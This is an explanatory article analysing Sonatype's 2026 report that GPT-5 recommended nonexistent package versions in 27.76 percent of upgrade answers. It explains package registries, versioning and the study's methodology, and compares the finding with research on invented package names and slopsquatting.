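# Sonatype's finding that 28 percent of AI dependency upgrade recommendations name versions that do not exist

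## Dependencies, versions and what Sonatype reported

In late January 2026 the software company Sonatype reported that GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, recommended software versions that did not exist in 10,235 of 36,870 answers, or 27.76 percent. Sonatype had asked the model which version of a software component a project should move to, and the model had to answer from its training, without current data. The components came from applications that companies were using. The result appeared in Sonatype's yearly report on open source software, *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain*.

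### Dependencies, registries and manifests

Programmers rarely write every part of a program themselves. A web application usually takes its web server and database connector from other people's projects, most of them open source, which means anyone may read and reuse the code. Each of these is a dependency, which is outside software that a program needs to build or run. Developers distribute such software as packages through a registry, a public service that stores their published versions. Most programming languages have one main registry, and Sonatype's study covered four of them. The table gives their size at the end of 2025, by Sonatype's count.

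| Registry | Language | Packages | Published versions | Versions added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript | 5.59 million | 65.56 million | 11.18 million |
| Maven Central | Java | 0.81 million | 24.95 million | 3.3 million |
| NuGet | .NET | 0.76 million | 14.02 million | 2.4 million |
| PyPI | Python | 0.82 million | 8.85 million | 1.54 million |

That makes about 113 million versions in total. About 18 million of them, or one in six, appeared during 2025. Spam and malware account for part of the growth.

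A project declares its dependencies in a manifest, a file that lists the packages it needs and the versions it will accept. In a JavaScript project the manifest is package.json; in a Java project that uses the build tool Maven it is pom.xml. A very small package.json could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "notes-api",
  "dependencies": {
    "fastify": "^5.6.0"
  }
}
```

The project needs one package, Fastify, a framework for building web servers. The caret in front of the version number turns it into a range. According to Yarn's *Versions of dependencies*, part of the manual for a program that installs JavaScript packages, ^3.1.4 allows any version from 3.1.4 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. Similarly, ^5.6.0 allows 5.7.0 and 5.8.1 but not 6.0.0. A tilde sets a narrower range, so ~3.1.4 excludes 3.2.0 and above. npm's *package.json*, the official description of the file, specifies that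 a bare number means exactly that version.

When a developer installs the project, a package manager reads the manifest, looks up the published versions in the registry and downloads one that fits. If none fits, the installation fails. In JavaScript, npm is the name of both the registry and its package manager.

Fastify has its own dependencies, which have dependencies in turn. The packages listed in a project's manifest are its direct dependencies, and all the other packages they bring in are indirect dependencies. Each package in this tree can specify a range of versions, so installing from the same manifest a month apart may produce different software. A lockfile prevents this by recording the versions the package manager chose. In Copes's example in *The package-lock.json guide*, the manifest specifies Fastify ^5.6.0, and the lockfile records that npm selected 5.6.0, where it downloaded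 the file, and a checksum for verifying it. According to npm's *package-lock.json*, later installations that use the lockfile reproduce the same tree even if newer versions have been released.

Sonatype asked GPT-5 only about direct dependencies, according to its *Methodology*. A developer can change a direct dependency by editing a line of the manifest. An indirect dependency takes more work to change because another package requires it, though npm lets a project override that requirement, for instance to replace a version that has a known security problem.

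### What a version number promises

Many projects number their releases according to *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* (SemVer), a specification originally written by Tom Preston-Werner, a cofounder of the code-hosting site GitHub. A version number has the form major.minor.patch, and the part that increases indicates what kind of change to expect. If Fastify goes from 5.6.0 to 5.6.1, a patch release, it should contain only bug fixes that leave existing code working. A minor release, 5.7.0, should add features that are compatible with the old ones. A major release, 6.0.0, contains a breaking change, which means code written for version 5 may stop working until somebody rewrites it.

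Each part of a version number is a whole number that counts upward, so 1.10.0 comes after 1.9.0. Below 1.0.0, anything may change at any time. Once developers release a version, they must not change its contents, and even a one-line correction needs a new version number.

The specification defines what a version number means and how numbers follow one another, but not which releases a project will make. Suppose a project publishes 5.6.1 and then 5.7.0. Version 5.6.2 is also a valid number, and only a check of the registry can show that it was never released.

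The numbering also doesn't guarantee that an upgrade will go smoothly, because maintainers decide for themselves whether a change is compatible and sometimes get it wrong. SemVer advises developers to verify that upgrades work as advertised, and it includes instructions for maintainers who accidentally break compatibility in a minor release.

### Reasons to upgrade and reasons to wait

The most pressing reason to upgrade is a security flaw in the version a project already uses. The CVE Program maintains a public catalogue of such flaws, with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability (CVE Program, *About CVE*). Each record contains an identifier such as CVE-1999-0067, a brief description of the flaw, and references to reports and advisories about it (MITRE, *About CVE Records*).

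A flaw's severity is rated on a separate scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives the bands for the current versions of the scale: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. According to the same page, the score measures severity, not risk. A critical flaw may matter little to a program that never runs the affected code. A high score can also result from missing information, because NVD assumes the worst and assigns a 10 when a vendor announces a vulnerability without any details.

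Projects often leave a flaw in place long after a fix is available. Log4Shell is a critical vulnerability in Log4j, a Java library for writing log files. Log4j's developers fixed it more than four years before Sonatype's 2026 report. In the press release for that report, Sonatype (2026) still counted 42 million downloads of vulnerable versions in 2025. Automated build systems download the same file repeatedly, so this is not a count of developers, but it does show that new builds still use old versions.

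Inertia and breaking changes each explain part of this. Sonatype estimated that moving all the dependencies of a typical company application to their latest versions would take 314 hours of developer time, or $29,516 at $94 an hour. Moving to versions that Sonatype's own method selected to avoid breaking changes would take an estimated 58 hours. Sonatype calculated both figures by sorting upgrades into four groups by number of breaking changes and assigning each group an estimated number of hours, without timing developers at work. The size of the gap therefore depends on those assumptions, though few developers would dispute that avoiding breaking changes saves time.

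A developer with an ageing dependency has to find a release that is new enough to contain the fix and close enough to the current one for the code to keep working. Asking a language model can be quicker than looking this up, but the model's training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called its training cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the model's cutoff as 30 September 2024, while the model is dated 7 August 2025. Sonatype took its components from scans of company applications between June and August 2025. By the first of those scans, GPT-5's knowledge was eight months old, and all 18 million versions that reached the four registries in 2025 came after its cutoff. Developers can turn on OpenAI's web search tool for GPT-5, but Sonatype was testing what the model would recommend without live data.

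### Sonatype's business

Sonatype, headquartered in Fulton, Maryland, maintains the public repository Maven Central, which served about 839 billion downloads in 2025. It also created Nexus Repository, which companies use to store and manage packages internally, and sells security tools for finding vulnerable dependencies and keeping malicious ones out. It says it has nearly 2,000 customer organisations, including 70 percent of the Fortune 100.

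Sonatype launched Sonatype Guide, a product for AI-assisted programming, on 9 December 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Sonatype debuts guide to secure AI-assisted software development* (2025) reported that the company wanted to address models' reliance on public data that may be months or years out of date. InfoQ's *Sonatype Launches Guide to Enhance Safety in AI-Assisted Code Generation* (2026) describes Guide as sitting between AI coding tools and the open source ecosystem. It connects to those tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving a language model access to outside data and services. When a coding assistant is about to recommend a package, Guide intercepts the recommendation and steers the assistant towards a version that Sonatype's data marks as secure and reliable. The MCP server is free to use, according to Sonatype's product page, *Dependency Management for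 AI-Powered Development*, but Guide is a commercial product, and its AWS marketplace listing, *Sonatype Guide*, names Sonatype as the seller.

Sonatype's explanation of the 27.76 percent closely matches what this product offers. *From Guesswork to Grounded*, the chapter of the report that contains the finding, attributes the errors to a lack of live data, because a model without access to a list of existing versions predicts one instead. The chapter's solution is to supply registry and vulnerability data while the model is answering. Sonatype reports that its own system, which has such data, produced no nonexistent versions for the same components.

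Sonatype advertises Guide on the same web page as the finding, and its press release ends with an invitation to register for the product. Sonatype also reports that the National Vulnerability Database left about 65 percent of open source CVE records without a severity score, and the company sells vulnerability data of its own. This commercial interest is a better reason for caution about Sonatype's explanation and proposed remedy than about its count. Whether a version exists is a matter of public record, so a false claim about it would be fairly easy to expose. But a company that sells live data has a commercial reason to conclude that models need it.

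### How one model became "AI"

When Sonatype announced Guide seven weeks before the report, it cited the forthcoming study and said that the leading language models "hallucinate packages up to 27% of the time" (Sonatype, 2025). ("Hallucinate" means that a model produces false information as though it were fact.) The published study supports a narrower claim. It tested one model and counted nonexistent versions of real packages. Recommending a package that does not exist is a different error, with different dangers.

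The press release of 28 January 2026 was more specific. It named GPT-5, as the chapter itself did, and rounded the figure to 27.8 percent. But the report's summary page credits the result only to a "leading LLM" (large language model). In a blog post accompanying the report, Sonatype's *Trust At Machine Scale*, co-founder and chief technology officer Brian Fox describes a test of what happens when "AI" recommends upgrades, without naming a model.

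Much of the press followed the looser wording. Techzine put "AI" in its headline and never mentioned GPT-5. SD Times attributed the nonexistent versions to "AI models" and gave the rate as 27.75 percent. A reader of either article would reasonably conclude that Sonatype had tested a range of systems. ITPro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI* did name the model. The oddest wording is on Sonatype's product page for Guide, which says that "27.76% of AI coding assistants" referenced nonexistent versions. This misstates a share of one model's answers as a share of coding assistants.

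SD Times and ITPro also repeated a statement in the press release from Katie Norton, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, that developers accept an average of 39 percent of AI-generated code without revision. That figure is about generated code in general, so combining it with Sonatype's 28 percent does not show how many invented versions reach finished software. A request for a version that does not exist also normally fails at installation, whether or not anybody reviewed it.

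In March 2026, Sonatype published a follow-up study of several newer models, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*. The follow-up calls the January work "Part 1" and identifies it as a test of GPT-5.

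## How the 27.76 percent figure was measured

The percentage depends on how Sonatype selected the components, worded the question and checked the answers. Sonatype explained some of these choices only in March 2026 and has never explained others.

### The applications and their dependencies

Companies use Sonatype's tools to scan their applications for open source packages. For the January study, Sonatype started with a sample of applications scanned between June and August 2025. It dropped every scan that found 10 components or fewer, to exclude tests, setup runs and incomplete results. That cutoff will also have removed some real but very small applications.

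A company may scan one application at several stages, from early development to daily operation. For each application, Sonatype chose the most mature stage available and kept only the first valid scan from that stage within the three months. A scan of a released application therefore took precedence over one from development.

Sonatype collected 36,870 components from these scans, all of them direct dependencies that its software recognised as coming from Maven Central, npm, PyPI or NuGet. The same chapter's comparison of upgrade strategies covers 856 applications. Sonatype calls the applications a sample of enterprise applications but has not explained how it chose them, so they may not resemble the work of students, hobbyists or small firms.

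In its March follow-up, Sonatype described the sample as approximately 37,000 unique pairs of package and version. A release therefore appears once even if 300 applications use it, and a package appears ten times if the applications use ten different releases of it. A release of an obscure library used in one application counts as much as a release of a web framework used in hundreds. This description very probably fits the January data too, because the follow-up used the same applications, and its total of about 258,000 answers from seven models works out at roughly 36,860 per model.

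### The question Sonatype put to GPT-5

Sonatype printed the prompt in the PDF edition of its report. It asked GPT-5 to help a production engineering team decide on an upgrade path and, using its best knowledge, to recommend a target version. Sonatype's software filled in the package name, the version in use and the registry. Sonatype also instructed the model to "still provide a specific version and explain any uncertainty" if newer releases might exist outside its knowledge.

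That instruction made it hard for GPT-5 to answer "I don't know", because it had to supply a version number even if it put its doubts in the explanation. It could name the version already in use, but the prompt doesn't mention that option, and "upgrade path" suggests a change of version. The prompt also has no instruction to avoid versions that might not exist. A human expert without internet access might give the last release they remembered and advise the team to check the registry. GPT-5 could similarly name an older release it knew and explain the uncertainty.

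The prompt is reasonable, since a developer could easily ask a question this way and a program that edits manifests automatically often needs a specific version number. But the result applies to a model whose prompt pushes it to answer.

GPT-5 returned a version, a confidence label (high, medium or low) and a short rationale in each answer, formatted as JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. The report includes two sample answers, both apparently from a model with access to Sonatype's data. One recommends version 5.0.3 of the npm package color with high confidence, on the grounds that it is the latest version and has no known vulnerabilities.

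Each request covered one dependency, and Sonatype processed many requests at the same time. The prompt does not include the rest of the manifest, the lockfile or any of the application's code. GPT-5 therefore chose a version without knowing which other packages the version had to work with.

Sonatype ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The available levels are minimal, low, medium and high. More reasoning can't supply releases that were missing from the model's training data, but it might lead the model to fall back on an older version that it can recall reliably. Sonatype has not reported results for any other level, so the setting's effect on the 27.76 percent figure is unknown.

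An independent study suggests that the form of a request can matter a good deal. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten models, seven of them newer than GPT-5, write Python code for 1,000 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They ran every question in two ways. One required the model to write a version number in a comment beside each package it used, and the other required a separate manifest, requirements.txt, with a version for each package.

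The models often left versions out of the manifests. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, gave a version for 95 percent of packages in the comments, and 8.7 percent of those versions were invalid. In the manifests it gave a version for only 6 percent of packages, and 1.1 percent of those versions were invalid (two out of about 176). All ten models had a lower error rate in the manifests than in the comments.

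A model may make fewer mistakes when it can skip packages it is unsure about. That can't fully explain the difference, because one small model, Qwen3-30B, gave versions more often in its manifests than in its comments and still made fewer errors in the manifests. These rates are not comparable with Sonatype's, since the models were writing new code and had no current version to upgrade. But they suggest that a different prompt could have produced a noticeably different figure from 27.76 percent, even with GPT-5 and the same packages.

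### How Sonatype checked whether a version exists

The January report does not include a rule for deciding that a version is nonexistent. It describes the invented releases only as ones that "would never resolve in a live repository", meaning that a package manager could not find and download them. The methodology of the March follow-up does include a rule. Sonatype looked up each recommended version in its own package registry and classified it as a hallucination if it was missing. If the model returned the version already in use, Sonatype classified the answer separately as inaction.

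Sonatype probably used the same rule in January, because Brian Fox described the later run as "the exact same test" in an interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026). But the January results have only two categories, hallucinated and valid, so any no-change recommendations must be among the valid answers.

"Sonatype's package registry" means the company's own record of published versions across the four public registries. Sonatype runs Maven Central, so it has the original data for Java. For npm, PyPI and NuGet it relies on a copy, and any release missing from that copy would be wrongly counted as nonexistent. Such gaps are probably rare, because the company's products rely on the same data, but outsiders cannot check this without a list of the versions Sonatype rejected.

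Small differences in how versions are written could also affect the figure. A model might write v5.6.0 where the registry has 5.6.0, or leave off a suffix such as -jre that some Java packages use in version numbers. A strict comparison would reject both answers, although a developer would quickly see which version was intended. Sonatype has not said whether it corrected for this.

Withdrawn releases are also hard to classify, and Sonatype's rule does not mention them. On PyPI, maintainers can "yank" a faulty release, which tells package managers to avoid it in normal use. Wang and colleagues counted yanked releases as invalid, along with versions absent from PyPI's release history and packages that PyPI does not have. Sonatype's January chapter counts hijacked packages among the model's "hallucinations", which is a loose use of the word because somebody did publish the hijacked releases.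 A few such cases would hardly change a total of more than 10,000.

The measurement can also err in the opposite direction, because a version the model guessed may happen to exist. GPT-5 recommended version 5.0.1 of color, which attackers released after the model's training cutoff, so the model can't have learned of it in training. A registry check cannot distinguish a version the model remembered from one it guessed correctly, so the 72.24 percent of answers that passed are not all evidence of knowledge. The later the check, the more time projects have had to publish versions that match the model's guesses. Sonatype used its November 2025 data for the original study's upgrade strategies, but it has not given a date for the registry check.

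### The count and its margin of error

Sonatype published its counts separately for each confidence label: 23 nonexistent versions among the high-confidence answers, 4,504 among the medium and 5,708 among the low. Adding them gives the headline figure:

23 + 4,504 + 5,708 = 10,235

10,235 ÷ 36,870 = 27.76 percent

The valid answers add up to 26,635, and the two groups together make 36,870, so the published numbers are consistent.

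The sample is so large that chance adds very little uncertainty. For a simple random sample of *n* answers, the standard error of a proportion *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.2776 × 0.7224 ÷ 36,870), or about 0.23 percentage points. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, just under half a point either way, so the range is about 27.3 to 28.2 percent.

This calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the others, which is not quite true. If a package appears in the sample with ten different current versions, GPT-5 may recommend the same nonexistent version, such as 4.9.2, all ten times. In an extreme case, every package would appear four times, and its four answers would always be either all valid or all nonexistent. The sample would then be only as informative as one a quarter of its size, and the margin would double to a little over 0.9 points, which is still small.

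If Sonatype had drawn another 36,870 components in the same way, it would very likely have found a similar rate. The margin of error does not cover how the rate might change with a different prompt, kind of application or definition of a wrong answer. These are the larger sources of uncertainty, and a bigger sample would not reduce them.

### What the denominator contains

Sonatype called all 36,870 answers "upgrade recommendations", but some of them probably advised no change. A no-change recommendation is almost certain to pass the existence check, because the company is already using that version. Including these answers lowers the hallucination rate without showing that the model can name any other real release.

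Sonatype has not published how many no-change recommendations GPT-5 made. In the March study, it gave a rate of about 17 percent for earlier models as a group and showed GPT-5's rate only as an unlabelled bar in a chart. In the podcast interview, Fox put the earlier rate at "basically 10%", in a comparison that seems to start from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The table only illustrates what each figure would mean if it applied to GPT-5.

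| Assumed share of no-change answers | Answers that propose another version | Nonexistent versions as a share of these |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 36,870 | 27.8 percent |
| 10 percent | 33,183 | 30.8 percent |
| 17 percent | 30,602 | 33.4 percent |

On the 17 percent assumption, about one in three of GPT-5's proposals to change version would have named a version that didn't exist. The model's answers and the number of errors are the same in every row. The published figure measures how often a question to GPT-5 ends in an invented version. The rate is higher, though not exactly known, for someone about to put a new version number from GPT-5 into a manifest.

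The sample probably also contains packages that were already at their latest release. For these, GPT-5 could avoid inventing a version only by recommending the current one or an older one. Since the prompt asked for a version to target, these packages may have produced a large share of the errors. Sonatype has not reported how many such packages the sample contained.

The age of the versions in use also matters, because applications scanned in August 2025 could contain releases up to eleven months newer than GPT-5's training cutoff. In those cases, the prompt gave the model a version number that was probably absent from its training data. If most of the errors came from these packages, the 27.76 percent would largely reflect the gap between the model's training and the date of the scans. If the errors were just as common for packages whose current and later releases all came out well before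 the cutoff, the problem would lie more in the model's recall of versions released before the cutoff. Sonatype could separate the two explanations by sorting its results by release date, but it has not published such a breakdown.

### What Sonatype has not published

The prompt refers to a schema, a description of the exact form the answer must take, but Sonatype did not print it. The omission is small but could matter, because the model could decline to name a version only if the schema allowed an empty version field.

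Sonatype has released neither the list of components nor GPT-5's answers. The web edition of the chapter refers readers to an "LLM Recommendation Generation" section of the methodology, but the methodology has no section with that name. Its three paragraphs on the comparison of upgrade strategies include only one sentence about GPT-5. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, released their code and dataset, so other researchers can check which versions they counted as invalid.

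Sonatype doesn't give hallucination rates for the individual registries either. The 27.76 percent figure is an average over four registries, weighted by the number of components from each. In the March study, Sonatype called npm the hardest for models to navigate reliably and found the most caution on PyPI, so the rates could differ considerably. That study's comparison of security results covers every registry "with a meaningful sample size" but leaves out NuGet, the .NET registry, which suggests that NuGet's share of the data was small and that .NET developers can learn little from the average.

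Sonatype has not reported any repeat runs, although a language model can give different answers to the same question. With so many questions, this variation would barely change the overall rate, but repeat runs would show whether GPT-5 fails on the same packages every time or only occasionally invents a version for a given package. Asking twice might expose an error, but only if GPT-5 doesn't fail on that package every time. GPT-5 was also one of the seven models in the March study, where Sonatype put its rate at around one in four. It is unclear whether Sonatype asked GPT-5 the questions again or reused the earlier answers.

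Other researchers have little time left to test the same model, because OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5 from its standard API on 11 December 2026, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access after that. Until then, researchers could repeat Sonatype's method, but they could not repeat the study itself without its component list.

### From a test of recall to everyday programming

The January study is good evidence about one model's recall. When GPT-5 had to name a version from memory for packages that companies use, it often gave one that Sonatype could not find. Problems with spelling, withdrawn releases and gaps in the registry copy would have to affect thousands of answers to overturn that result, and there is no sign that they did.

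In the chapter, Sonatype describes its purpose more broadly, as measuring how "ungrounded AI coding agents behave in practice". But a coding agent can open the project's files, run a package manager and react to an error message. GPT-5 answered a single question in Sonatype's test and could do none of these things. Sonatype also concedes that production AI systems might decline to answer when they are uncertain, which the prompt discouraged GPT-5 from doing.

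The 27.76 percent figure is also hard to apply to daily work because it weights each package and version equally, while developers ask about some packages more often than others. If GPT-5 is more accurate on popular packages than on obscure ones, the error rate across real requests would be lower. It could also be higher, because some popular packages release new versions so often that a model's training data on them quickly goes out of date. Estimating the rate in daily work would require a record of what developers ask, which tools their assistants have, and how often an assistant gives a version number without looking it up.

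Sonatype checked GPT-5's recommendations against the registry but did not put them into a manifest and try to install them. Fox told the podcast that the build would fail immediately if a version was made up and that the tool would detect the error fairly quickly, so a made-up version mostly wastes time and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. The January report does not include measurements of either.

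## Nonexistent versions compared with nonexistent packages

A model can recommend a package that doesn't exist, a version that doesn't exist, or a real release that is a poor choice. These mistakes differ in what a developer notices afterwards and in how an attacker could use them. Sonatype's 27.76 percent figure covers only nonexistent versions.

### Four errors

A hallucinated version is a nonexistent version of a real package. Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that opencv-python 4.8.0 was a common example. OpenCV, an image-processing library, gives its Python releases four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76, and the models left off the last part. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B each made this mistake 16 times.

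A hallucinated package is a name missing from the registry altogether. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked for a tool that draws a database diagram, the model suggested using @dbml/sql-to-dbml for part of the job. npm has other packages with the @dbml prefix, but not that one.

A stale version exists and may install without trouble, but the project has since released newer ones. When the models in Wang and colleagues' study specified a version of numpy, a numerical library, it was 1.24.3 in 43 percent of cases. By April 2025, numpy had reached 2.2.5.

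A vulnerable version also exists, but it has a publicly recorded security flaw. Wang and colleagues use the example of cryptography 41.0.3, which installs without an error or a warning despite having seven known CVEs. A release can be both stale and vulnerable. One such release is requests 2.31.0, which made up 75 percent of the versions that the models gave for requests, a library for fetching data from the web.

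Sonatype's 27.76 percent figure includes only hallucinated versions. GPT-5 had no chance to invent a package, because each question named one that a company was already using. Sonatype counted stale and vulnerable versions as valid answers because they passed the registry check.

### What package managers do when a version is missing

Brian Fox of Sonatype said that a build fails immediately if a version is made up. That is true when the manifest asks for one exact version, but many manifests ask for a range, and the installation can then succeed with a different release.

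Suppose a package has versions 5.6.1 and 5.7.0 but never had a 5.6.2, and a model recommends 5.6.2. The table shows what happens with each way of writing that version in a manifest.

| Tool | Manifest entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| npm | 5.6.2 | Fails |
| npm | ^5.6.2 | Installs 5.7.0 |
| pip | ==5.6.2 | Fails |
| pip | ~=5.6.2 | Fails |
| pip | >=5.6.2 | Installs 5.7.0 |
| Maven | 5.6.2 | Fails |
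| NuGet | 5.6.2 | Installs 5.7.0 with a warning |

npm's documentation for its install command confirms that a request for a specific version fails if nobody has published it. But npm saves new dependencies as ranges by default, so entries with a caret are common. A developer or coding agent that changes only the number after the caret may never see an error.

pip, the standard package manager for Python, offers several operators. According to pip's *Dependency Resolution*, == accepts only the version given and >= accepts anything from that version upward. The operator ~= is in between, and ~=5.6.2 accepts only later releases in the 5.6 series. When nothing fits, pip reports that it could not find a matching version and lists the ones it did find. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *No matching distribution found for X*, a help page for users of its computing systems, advises them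 to check both the name and the version.

Maven does not look for a nearby release when a pom.xml gives a plain version number. Apache Maven's help page for failed downloads lists a nonexistent artifact, for instance due to a typo in the version, as the first possible cause. A missing repository setting, a failed login or a network problem can produce the same error, so a developer may check these before suspecting the version.

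NuGet is the clearest exception to Fox's statement. According to Microsoft's *Package References in Project Files*, a plain 3.6.0 in a .NET project file means "3.6.0 or higher", and NuGet chooses the lowest available release in that range. In an example from NuGet's documentation, a project requires 2.1 or higher, but 2.1 is missing, so NuGet picks 2.2.

NuGet can also install a version further from the one requested. In Microsoft's explanation of the warning, a package depends on version 4.0.0 of another package, and NuGet installs 5.0.0. If the dependency follows semantic versioning, this is a new major version and may contain breaking changes. The build continues unless the team has set warnings to stop it.

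All of these substitutions work only if a release above the invented number has been published. If the model had recommended 5.8.0 when 5.7.0 was the latest release, every entry in the table would fail. Microsoft's *NuGet Error NU1102* describes this case, and the error message includes the nearest version that NuGet found.

Sonatype's statement that the invented releases "would never resolve in a live repository" is therefore correct for exact requests and for version numbers higher than the latest release. It is too strong when the invented version falls between two real releases and the manifest accepts a range. Sonatype has not reported how many of its 10,235 cases fell between real releases, so the number that would have stopped a build is unknown.

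A substitution may be harmless, and it may even give the project a newer release than any in the model's training data. But nobody chose that release, and the manifest still names a version that doesn't exist. A developer who later investigates a bug would have to check the lockfile or build output to learn which version the program uses.

### Who could exploit each error

A hallucinated package is dangerous because anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the package names it invents and publish malware under one of them. When the model later recommends the same name to a developer, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the older practice of registering misspelled package names.

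The attack needs no access to the model or to the developer's computer. Churilov notes that publishing on PyPI and npm is free, requires little more than an email address and involves no review of first uploads. An attacker's main expense is asking the questions, and Churilov's collection of almost 200,000 answers cost about $1,160. A coding agent that installs packages by itself can remove the last human check. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PackMonitor* that the malicious code may then run in the agent's own environment.

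A hallucinated version doesn't give outsiders this opening, since normally only a package's maintainers can publish new versions. An outsider who notices that models keep recommending opencv-python 4.8.0 cannot upload a release with that number. An attacker usually can't replace the contents of an old release either. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports that most registries have disabled the reuse of version numbers.

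One exception is a hijacked maintainer account. In 2021 attackers took over ua-parser-js, an npm package with 7 million weekly downloads, and used it to distribute malware. A hijacker could choose a version number that models often invent, but this would add little to the attack because an ordinary next release already reaches every project whose version range accepts it. The hijacked release of color that GPT-5 recommended was dangerous for the same reason, even without an invented version number.

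Private packages are another exception. Companies often keep packages written for internal use in a private registry. If the same name is free on a public registry, an outsider can publish a package there under that name, with any version number. A package manager that searches both registries may then install the outsider's package. This attack is known as dependency confusion, and Churilov cites the researcher Alex Birsan's 2021 account of it.

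Here an invented version could increase the risk. Suppose the company's latest internal release is 2.4.0 and a model recommends 3.0.0. The private registry has no such release, so any 3.0.0 that turns up comes from the outsider. Companies can prevent this by restricting each package to a specified registry. Sonatype's sample contained only components from four public registries, so its result does not measure this risk.

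Li and Gao also describe plugins for the automated systems that build and test software, a case outside Sonatype's study. The plugins' version labels are often tags or branches in a code repository, which people can delete and reuse. This makes it easier to create a missing label than to publish a missing version on npm or PyPI, although an outsider would still need someone with repository access to accept the change.

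An attacker doesn't need to manipulate a package registry to exploit a vulnerable version. Anyone who can reach the flawed code in a running application can try to attack it, and they can learn where to look from the public record of the flaw. An outdated version carries this risk only if it also has a flaw.

### How often models invent package names

The best-known measurement of how often models recommend nonexistent packages is in *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security 2025). Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Of the packages recommended, 19.7 percent did not exist, with 205,474 different names among them.

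Even at the time, the 19.7 percent average greatly overstated the rate for commercial models. According to Churilov's summary of the study, commercial models averaged 5.2 percent and open-source models 21.7 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent.

Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with five newer models and the same roughly 40,000 questions about Python and JavaScript. The program extracted package names from install commands and import statements, the lines of code that load a package. In November, Churilov checked the names against PyPI and npm, using two methods for each registry, and counted a name as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov also compared creation dates, so that a name still counted as an error if the package was registered after a model had generated the name.

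| Model | Invented names as a share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 percent | 2.34 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 percent | 2.75 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 percent | 3.39 percent |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 percent | 2.66 percent |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 percent | 2.15 percent |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other. It declined or gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

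These rates are about the same as those of the commercial models of 2024. The main improvement is in open models, since DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, now performs like its commercial competitors. The true rates could be somewhat higher, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the models may have seen them in training. The models also could not look anything up.

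Small models that developers run on their own computers still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6 percent of its Python package names, and a Qwen model of similar size invented 49 percent of its Ruby package names. Larger models from the same families had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower.

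The definition of an invented package can change the result as much as the choice of model. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested local coding models and flagged 179 of 823 package names, or 21.7 percent. About half of the flagged names, or about 11 percent of all the names, were missing from PyPI. The rest were registered packages with suspicious details. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth in the November revision. The largest correction was for correct code that had been counted as wrong, because a Python package can have one name on PyPI and another in an import statement. Programs import pillow as PIL, for instance.

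An attacker gains most from a package name that many models invent. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that five newer models mostly invented names that appeared only once. Churilov used a far larger set of questions and found 104 names that all five models had invented. Attackers cannot register some of these names because an organisation controls the prefix or PyPI blocks the name.

By early November, people had registered 25 (about 1 percent) of the 2,282 package names that the models invented in April 2026. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the names, but a registry does not record why somebody took a name.

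Churilov accidentally made the list of 104 shared names public on 30 April, which provided a test of whether publicity attracts attackers. Only one of the names was registered in the following six months, about the same rate as for names that had never been public, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. Churilov also found that models suggested at least 23 names whose packages had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

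### Why 19.7 percent and 27.76 percent cannot be compared

The two headline figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that models are worse at versions than at names, or that the problem grew between 2024 and 2026. Spracklen and colleagues let the models choose which packages to use while writing code, so a model could stay with familiar packages and mention each of them many times. Sonatype chose the packages, including obscure ones, and required a version number for each.

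The denominators also differ. The 19.7 percent is a share of the packages recommended in generated code, where a single answer can contain several or none. Sonatype's rate is a share of upgrade questions, each of which has exactly one recommendation. The 19.7 percent is also an average over 16 models, with open models producing most of the errors, while Sonatype's January figure comes from GPT-5 alone.

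Package names also change less often than versions, usually staying the same for years, so a model can learn a name from thousands of examples. New versions keep appearing after training ends, and a version that was right to recommend last month may be a poor choice today. A low rate of invented package names would therefore not show that a model knows current versions.

A fairer comparison counts both errors in the same answers. Wang and colleagues did this for the versions that the ten models they tested wrote in code comments. Of 2,998 invalid entries, 2,757 were invented versions of real packages and 241 involved a package name missing from PyPI, so invented versions were about eleven times as common. Some of the name errors came from gaps in the community-maintained list that the researchers used to match import names to packages.

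This ratio probably overstates the difference for programming in general, because the study included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, which tend to be established packages with familiar names. Still, it suggests that models make more mistakes with version numbers than with package names for well-known Python libraries.

### What an invented version costs

Sonatype calls the effect of nonexistent versions "operational drag", which is milder language than it uses in its warnings about malware. Installation usually fails, and the developer then looks up the real versions, picks one and reruns the build. This may take a few minutes for a single package, especially if the error message lists the available releases.

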